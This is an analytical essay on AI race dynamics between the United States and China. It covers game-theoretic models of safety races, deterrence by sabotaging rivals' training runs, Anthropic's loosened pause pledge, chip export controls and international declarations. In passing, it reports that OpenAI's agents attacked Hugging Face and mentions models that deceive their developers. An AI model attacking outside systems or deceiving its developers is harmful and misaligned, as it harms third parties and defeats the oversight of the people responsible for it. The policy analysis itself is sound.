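Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams in two situations. In the first, capabilities vary widely (between 0 and 2) and enmity is 1. In the second, capabilities vary little (between 0 and 0.5) and enmity is 0.5.

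| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, wide variation, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, little variation, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched. If capabilities vary widely, a close race is more likely than a race between two weak teams, so making capabilities public is more dangerous. If capabilities vary little and the teams are less hostile to each other, keeping capabilities private is more dangerous.

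This result would weaken the case for governments to publish how far apart American and Chinese models are, but it assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this assumption with a lottery in which a higher score improves a state's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. In their model, a race's *decisiveness* is how much a small advantage improves those chances. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting back on safety is more likely to change who wins.

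In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, public information was safer than private information until decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead improves the chance of winning, reached about 6. At that level, a score 0.1 higher than a rival's gives a 65% chance of winning. Openness is therefore safer while research is unpredictable, but secrecy may be safer near the end of a race, when both sides know what remains to be done. A government cannot easily tell which stage it is in. The researchers also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can lead states to believe that small advantages matter.

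The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimate was wrong, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States still went on to build over 1,000 by 1965.

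The episode is good evidence that a mistaken belief can start a race, but weaker evidence about safety, because it shows how fast the Americans built missiles and not which precautions they skipped. The Manhattan Project is more relevant to safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay to allow more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test.

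The model also covers races in which both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster. States then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This assumption fits AI better than assuming that only the winner is dangerous, since even an unreleased prototype could attack Hugging Face.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether two states can avoid a race depends on what each would do if it knew the other was being careful. In a *prisoner's dilemma* each would race anyway, while in a *stag hunt* each would be careful too. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone.

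In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. The numbers are invented.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt**

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in the reward for racing against a careful rival, which falls from 4 to 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other would be careful.

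In the stag hunt, A should be careful if it trusts B enough. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*, while racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so being careful is better if *p* is above one half. Two states can stay careful indefinitely if they trust each other, but without that trust they will race, even though both would be better off being careful.

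Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, wrote about companies, but their analysis works for states too. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate
- a larger gain if both are careful
- a smaller loss for a side that is careful alone
- a smaller gain for a side that races alone
- a worse result if both race

Only two of these can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where a state does better by being careful than by racing if its rival is careful. One is raising the gain from mutual care, and the other is lowering the gain from racing alone. Promising to share the benefits of advanced AI with the loser of the race could do both.

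Once the states are in a stag hunt, the other changes also help. For example, if mutual racing were worth 0.5 instead of 1, A would need only a one-third chance that B will be careful. Convincing evidence that a race would end in disaster could lower the value of mutual racing in this way. Keeping data centres ready to resume work could also reduce the chance A needs, because a state that was careful alone would then lose less.

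Customers, courts and regulators can change the payoffs for companies, but no authority has similar power over the United States and China. Repeated dealings can partly make up for this, because a state that expects to meet its rival again may hold back to avoid retaliation. This makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. But if the first state to build some future system gained a decisive advantage, the loser might have no later chance to retaliate.

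Whether rivals are willing to stop also depends on the size of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and suggest that the results may also apply to states. When the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops. If two governments disagree about the danger, one may therefore prefer to stop if its rival does, while the rival prefers to continue regardless. The more worried government would then have good reason to doubt that its rival would match its restraint.

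Some developers describe their position as a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man speaks for a government.

In one version of the model, each firm fears that its rival may never stop, and the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. If trust is low, both race until a disaster occurs. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop at once or race until a disaster occurs. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race endlessly. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

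In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but never fully rules out a race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

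An experiment with people suggests that competition can encourage unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but its risk built up to as much as 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind, not just on their appetite for risk. However, unsafe players endangered only themselves. Ministers deciding about a shared danger might be more careful, or less careful if they expected others to suffer most of the harm.

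A treaty would not remove every reason to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for the benefits, disregard for the danger to others, and the wish to beat a rival to the prize. A developer with no rivals could still rush because it wants the benefits sooner.

### Racing to keep a safe lead

Many people who accept that races are dangerous think a democracy should still try to stay well ahead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that he still worried about a race, especially one between an equally matched United States and China. He therefore sees no conflict between opposing a race and supporting export controls on chips. Anthropic has since called for tighter controls to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic policy official, urged a Senate committee to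 keep the lead as large as possible.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but the formal model supports its reasoning. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. In the model, two equally matched rivals take no precautions, so anyone who wants the leader to give up its lead without an agreement has to explain why that would be safer.

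A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the American lead, so the United States could not take that much time alone without falling behind. To do so, it would need a much larger lead or an agreement with China, and Amodei proposes both keeping export controls and seeking coordination.

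Keeping a lead over a rival may conflict with reaching an agreement to slow down. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently second. Trying to widen the lead can also increase enmity. In the formal model, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.5 to 1 would raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 55%.

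A follower that is far behind may also take desperate risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The case for a safe lead is therefore strongest if the United States can stay ahead without convincing China that losing would ruin it.

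### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could also discourage a race by threatening to sabotage any attempt to win it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

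In their account, a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI would have a strong reason to stop it. It could secretly damage a training run, launch cyberattacks on data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. Because each state knows this, neither should try to dominate. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and not recommending attacks, much as Cold War strategists studied nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. They also suggest ways to keep the threat from causing a wider conflict.

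The proposal is attractive mainly because it requires little trust. A state doesn't have to believe its rival's promises if it can stop the rival from gaining by breaking them. The threat would probably work best against a single very large training run in a known location.

AI development seldom produces an event as clear as a missile launch. Several companies improve their models month by month, and nobody has defined the point at which a model becomes intolerable to a rival state. A state considering sabotage might therefore act too late, or act too early and attack an ordinary commercial project. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, since the victim would still have its researchers and probably copies of its work.

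*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the danger of escalation among the limits of deterrence by sabotage. A government whose data centre has been blown up may not accept that the attacker only wanted to restore the balance, and may retaliate.

Sabotage could even reduce safety directly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an attack that cut the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 90% at an enmity of 1, because the leader could take fewer precautions without being overtaken. Fear of attack also gives developers a reason to hide their work, which would make it harder for rivals to know when to worry. Supporters can answer that an effective threat never has to be carried out, and the model does not include threats. But governments would be relying on an untested threat, and it is unclear what would trigger an attack.

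### Whether "race" is the right word

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Such talk could encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation look naive, and so help to start a race.

Some people who call AI development a race benefit from doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based partly on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that technology companies have used competition with China to promote policies from military partnerships to lighter regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety rules that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His interest in saying so is a good reason to look at what China is doing, though it does not make the claim false.

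The Chinese government currently emphasizes spreading AI through the whole economy. It would probably put less effort into using AI in factories and hospitals if it were convinced that the first superhuman system would decide everything. But Brookings notes that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI, and that Alibaba alone plans to spend over $53 billion on it in three years. Chinese developers also compete hard to match the best American models. The word "race" therefore describes what the companies are doing better than it describes the government's known priorities, though these could change faster than outsiders would notice.

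Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma above, where both states would race whatever anyone said about the other. In a stag hunt, a state is careful only while it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too, so a speech that lowers this estimate from 60% to 40% can start a race that neither state wanted. Khrushchev's boast had much the same effect on the Americans.

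Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument that states are in a prisoner's dilemma where racing is the only rational choice, partly because one state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race. Their objection is convincing if the opponent is watching and still undecided, but it has less force if the opponent would race anyway.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a state about to lose the race might go to war to prevent its defeat. The winner might lose control of the superintelligence or use it to destroy democracy at home. They conclude that the states are in a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as a stag hunt, and that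 cooperation is preferable and achievable.

The argument about war is the strongest part because it uses only assumptions that supporters of racing already make. The argument about losing control also assumes that developers could not make the system safe in time. A government that thinks the technical danger is small could reject that assumption and keep racing. Even if both governments accepted the whole argument, they could still keep racing. In a trust dilemma, each may race only because it expects the other to.

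## What competition has done to safety commitments so far

Companies and governments have weakened several safety commitments since the start of 2025, often giving competition as the reason. The theory of races predicts this, but a company may also drop a promise because it is expensive, and a politician may drop a rule because voters or donors dislike it.

To blame rivalry between states for a change in a safety commitment, one needs evidence of the change, a stated reason that refers to foreign rivals, and grounds for thinking that profit, lobbying or domestic politics would not have led to the same change. The evidence is strong if a case has all three, moderate if it has only the first two, and weak if nobody responsible for the change mentioned foreign rivals.

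### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic wrote in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise also covered deployment and stayed in every version until February 2026.

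The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 makes no general promise to delay. It requires a delay only for "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even for these models, the requirement depends on competitors.

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
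|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Pause until safeguards are adequate | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds them |
| At least one close competitor lacks them | Pause until safeguards are adequate | No required delay |

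The last row probably describes the industry today. OpenAI and Google are close to Anthropic in ability, and xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's index. In that situation, Anthropic may argue that its model adds little to a danger others already pose. If it relies heavily on this argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' precautions, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust has more power here than over changes to the policy itself, where the board only has to consult it.

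Anthropic's main reason for loosening the promise was what it called a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acted in anticipation of this pressure and acknowledged that no pause had yet put it behind.

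Anthropic (2026) gave three further explanations in a post published with the policy. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. A model could pass most of the quick biology tests without anyone knowing whether it would help a real attacker, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND has said that its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

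One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

China does not appear in any of these explanations. Anthropic came closest when it complained that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". Rivalry between states could have affected Anthropic if fear of falling behind China led Washington to leave American developers unregulated, so that none of them could count on the others to hold back. But Anthropic's closest competitors are in California, and it would have faced much the same problem even if no Chinese company trained models.

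Profit is a serious alternative explanation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Nine months later the company raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and a firm promise to stop work would have been awkward to explain to investors. Anthropic could answer that a company interested only in profit would not have promised to delay when it is ahead, but that promise requires no delay while no company has a clear lead.

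The policy took effect on the day that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. Anthropic probably did not change the policy to please him, because the pause played no known part in that dispute and the company refused his terms two days later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming "competitive pressures" was an oversimplification but did not seem wrong. That is a fair judgement about competition between companies, but the case is weak evidence about rivalry between states.

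### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers had earlier included provisions about rivals in their frameworks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also still protect the public better than the rival does.

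Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them. Meta's framework of February 2025 had a similar effect because it placed a model at the most serious risk level only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A model no more dangerous than a rival's existing product might therefore not count.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how such flexibility could speed up development, which would give every company a stronger reason to loosen its commitments further. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival should slow this process, but would not stop it if the rival kept lowering its standards.

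The conditional approach also has an advantage over an unconditional commitment, because a company that promises to match its competitors' precautions gives them a reason to be careful. But matching works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

These clauses don't distinguish between domestic and foreign rivals, so a reckless release in San Francisco would count as much as one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Anthropic's 2023 policy did mention a rogue state, but only as an example of a bad actor whose reckless development might justify loosening the rules in an extreme emergency.

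Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons is better evidence of rivalry between states. Google cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. The evidence is moderate because military contracts are also profitable, and Google won one worth up to $200 million five months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

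The index also shows that rivalry between Washington and Beijing cannot explain every lapse. One developer each from the United States, China and Europe failed overall. The European developer, Mistral, came last, although it works under the strictest AI law of the three regions and its home government is not seeking world dominance in AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

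### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

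The signatories are an unusual mixture. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. By 24 November they numbered more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

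Anthropic's published defence is more general. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Anthropic had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The "race to the top" defence has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But a company can lead its competitors towards better safety practices while still competing with them to build something dangerous.

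The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it did so openly, publishing the new text and its reasons the day the change took effect. Its record on legislation is mixed. It asked for changes that narrowed a California safety bill in 2024, then endorsed the state's SB 53 in 2025. The charge about self-improving AI is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic agrees about the danger and disputes only whether the world would be safer if the company stopped. Some signatories have commercial interests of their own, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

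The signatories blame Anthropic's ambition rather than China. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described a broader pressure when he resigned, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and "global competitors" than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). His account is useful because he saw both companies from the inside, but it does not show how much of the pressure came from abroad.

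Domestic politics can also make caution expensive for AI companies. Before selling its shares, Anthropic warned investors of possible "political backlash" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It had already lost its Pentagon business after refusing the government's terms.

### Washington's turn in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. Three days later he made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

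The change and the stated reason are both clear, but rivalry with China may not have been the main cause of the revocation. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its platform of July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed Washington. The party complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", which was a complaint about Democrats, not China. The new administration also revoked many of Biden's other orders, including ones that had nothing to do with China. The evidence that rivalry was the cause is therefore moderate for the general turn towards dominance and weak for the revocation.

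In 2026 the same administration became more cautious, although the rivalry continued. It withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, set up a testing scheme and obtained the White House Accord in September. The main change was that models had become good at hacking, which officials recognised as a threat to national security. A government can evidently pursue dominance and still demand precautions if it sees a danger as similar enough to a weapon.

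Companies and officials also use China as an argument against particular rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House about China's progress while asking for relief from state AI laws. Trump's order against those laws that December described a "race with adversaries for supremacy". Their argument has three premises:

1. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down to match.
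3. The lost ground would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

How much a safety rule slows American developers depends on the rule. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that most of them already had, so it should slow them very little. A compulsory six-month pause could use up most or all of the American lead over China, which is only about four to eight months. People who cite competition with China as an objection to both kinds of rule probably have other concerns as well.

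The argument has had limited success. The Senate rejected the ban on enforcing state AI laws, and California and New York passed AI laws anyway. Congress has not passed a federal AI safety law, but it has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, mostly for reasons unrelated to any race. Legislative gridlock and lobbying could explain much of its inaction on AI.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

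The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law and make European companies more competitive. Another reason was that the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and a company that had to follow the rules without them might have spent heavily on the wrong measures.

Lobbying is just as plausible a cause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The American government and American technology companies had also been pressing Europe to relax its digital rules. Rivalry also played a part, since European leaders worry about falling behind both the United States and China, but it is mainly economic and not a race for a decisive military advantage.

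The EU also kept its rules for the most capable models on schedule, and the AI Office gained its powers over those models in August 2026. The delay weakens protection against unfair or faulty decisions about individuals, but it is weak evidence of how Europe treats the dangers of frontier models. It is at best moderate evidence that rivalry between states lowers safety.

### How the chip controls work

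The United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. A seller needs a licence for any chip above certain performance limits, and the rules cover chips made in Taiwan because factories there use American technology.

Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded to each limit with a weaker chip just below it, and officials then tightened the limit. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, in return for 25% of the revenue. The newest chips remain forbidden. Under rules issued the next month, officials consider each application separately. Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test them first.

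A Chinese company could avoid the controls by training a model on rented chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, without importing any of them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

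The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

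"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score, or about 32 million units. A data centre could rent Chinese customers a little over a third of that capacity without reaching the limit. Linked data centres count as one, but a customer might rent from several unconnected ones.

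The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied by listing the steps they had taken since 2024.

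### Do chip controls buy time or destroy trust?

Supporters say that the controls let American developers take more care without losing first place, because training needs chips and China should fall further behind if it has fewer of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported the claim about chips in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The lead leaves time for some precautions. The 30 days of government testing in Trump's order of June 2026 would take up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of four to eight months.

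It is harder to show that anyone has used the time gained from the controls for safety. While the controls were in force, leading American developers weakened their pledges to pause, and the federal government revoked its main safety order. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November rule is meant to protect national security, and does not mention time for safety research. People such as Dario Amodei argue that the controls provide that time, but the government has not made using it for safety a condition of the policy.

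The time gained by US chip export controls may also run out. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites an Associated Press report that the controls helped China's chipmakers to grow. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Meituan did train a large model entirely on Chinese chips, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington had allowed. The controls can slow China for some years and still leave it less dependent on American technology afterwards.

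Critics think the controls destroy the trust that a safety agreement would need. China's leaders have good reason to see the controls as an attempt to keep the country permanently behind, and a government that expects to lose has less to gain from restraint. China's delegation complained about American technology restrictions at the two governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024.

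But China attended those talks, 19 months after the controls began, and Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met repeatedly in 2026. The controls have therefore strained relations without preventing contact. The evidence for lasting damage would be stronger if Beijing had refused a specific safety measure because of the controls. Trump's remark about Megaspeed suggests that the wish for good relations also weakens the controls.

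Licensing sales of the H200 while restricting access to rented chips may push Chinese developers towards buying chips, which gives outsiders less influence. This matters for safety because a data centre can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip after selling it.

Neither claim is proved. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but this helps safety only if the US government requires American developers to use their lead for safety work. The controls have probably also made China more suspicious. The United States could reduce that suspicion by saying which safety measures would lead it to relax the controls, but it would then need a way to check that China was carrying them out.

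### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States and its partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group formed less than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, counted nine governments. The State Department's list has ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. It does not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them.

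The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration promised to protect sensitive technologies, including software and manufacturing knowledge, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They plan five working groups, on subjects from "pro-innovation policy frameworks" to security and resilience.

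The declaration is mainly about theft, sabotage and dependence on unfriendly suppliers. None of the five groups is responsible for setting safety tests for models, so a government could meet every promise while its companies released dangerous models. The declaration did not weaken any existing safety commitment. Its effect on safety will be indirect. Better protection against theft would help keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands, but a bloc without China could make a wider agreement harder.

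Science and Technology Daily makes that last point and repeats the Chinese Foreign Ministry's objection to "exclusive blocs". It also calls the group's principles feeble, partly by quoting a Spanish think tank's comment that there was no mechanism to put them into practice. The think tank made that comment in January about the group's original declaration, before the working groups were proposed.

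The bloc is not especially united. The day after Singapore signed the declaration as a trusted partner, the US government published the chip rule that treats Singapore as having a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted to China.

### Where rivalry has raised caution

Fear of a foreign rival gives developers a strong reason to protect their model weights. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of highly capable models make theft difficult even for groups backed by the most powerful states, and the company plans "moonshot" research into how to do this. The policy adds that developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats in this way. The precaution would therefore be less necessary without rivalry.

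Companies secure their model weights to protect profits as well as because of rivalry between states. Securing weights does not make a model behave better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though nobody had stolen their weights. Government support for securing weights has also been uneven. The Biden administration created an export classification for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it, and the Commerce Department formally removed it in its November rule.

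Rivalry has also helped government testing survive, because officials who had dismissed "safety" were willing to fund much of the same work in the name of national security. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, it kept the testers and told them to examine foreign models as well as American ones. This led to CAISI's studies of DeepSeek, which gave the public independent measurements of a Chinese model. Staff who learn to test one country's models can use the same skills on another's.

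This support is biased towards dangers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Hacking and biological weapons fit easily under national security, but a model that deceives its own developer may get less attention. Customers and other governments also learn little from results that are kept secret.

American models that are good at hacking could encourage caution in China too, because they threaten banks and power stations there as much as in the United States. Concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos gives Beijing a reason to test Chinese models for the same ability, which its 2024 standard for chatbots does not require. But Beijing could also respond to that concern by building a model like Mythos as quickly as possible.

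## Shared norms: declarations, compacts and agreements between rivals

Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring the American and Chinese governments back to talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call its announcement in April 2026 the turning point. By September the two governments had agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Other governments and companies have signed declarations of their own. No court can enforce these texts as such, so they matter only if they help create norms that states and developers follow anyway.

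### How an expectation becomes a norm

The standard account of this process comes from two American political scientists, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998). They describe three stages:

1. *Emergence*. Campaigners, officials or experts try to persuade governments that some conduct is wrong or required.
2. *Cascade*. Once enough states accept the norm, others follow quickly, often because they want to look respectable and not because anyone has convinced them.
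3. *Internalisation*. Laws, professional training and routine make the norm so ordinary that few people argue about it.

A tipping point separates the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink put it at roughly a third of all states, which would now be about 64, but they add that some states matter more than others. A *critical* state is one whose absence would defeat the purpose of the norm.

Their main recent example was the ban on anti-personnel landmines. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty, which shows that fear of a rival can lead states to abandon a norm even after it has become law.

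The norm that developers should publish safety frameworks has moved through these stages unusually fast, from one company's practice in 2023 to Californian law in 2025. The norm that a developer should pause when its safeguards fall short emerged at the same time but has since weakened. A company that pauses could lose its lead to competitors, whereas publishing a framework takes some staff time.

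The United States and China are the critical states for frontier AI. A hundred other governments could agree on a rule for training the most capable models without changing how most developers train them.

### Five tests of a text

Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to judge a declaration. Five other tests are more useful:

- **How specific is it?** An outsider should be able to tell whether a party has broken it.
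- **Whom does it bind?** A promise by a government does not commit the companies in its territory unless the government passes a law.
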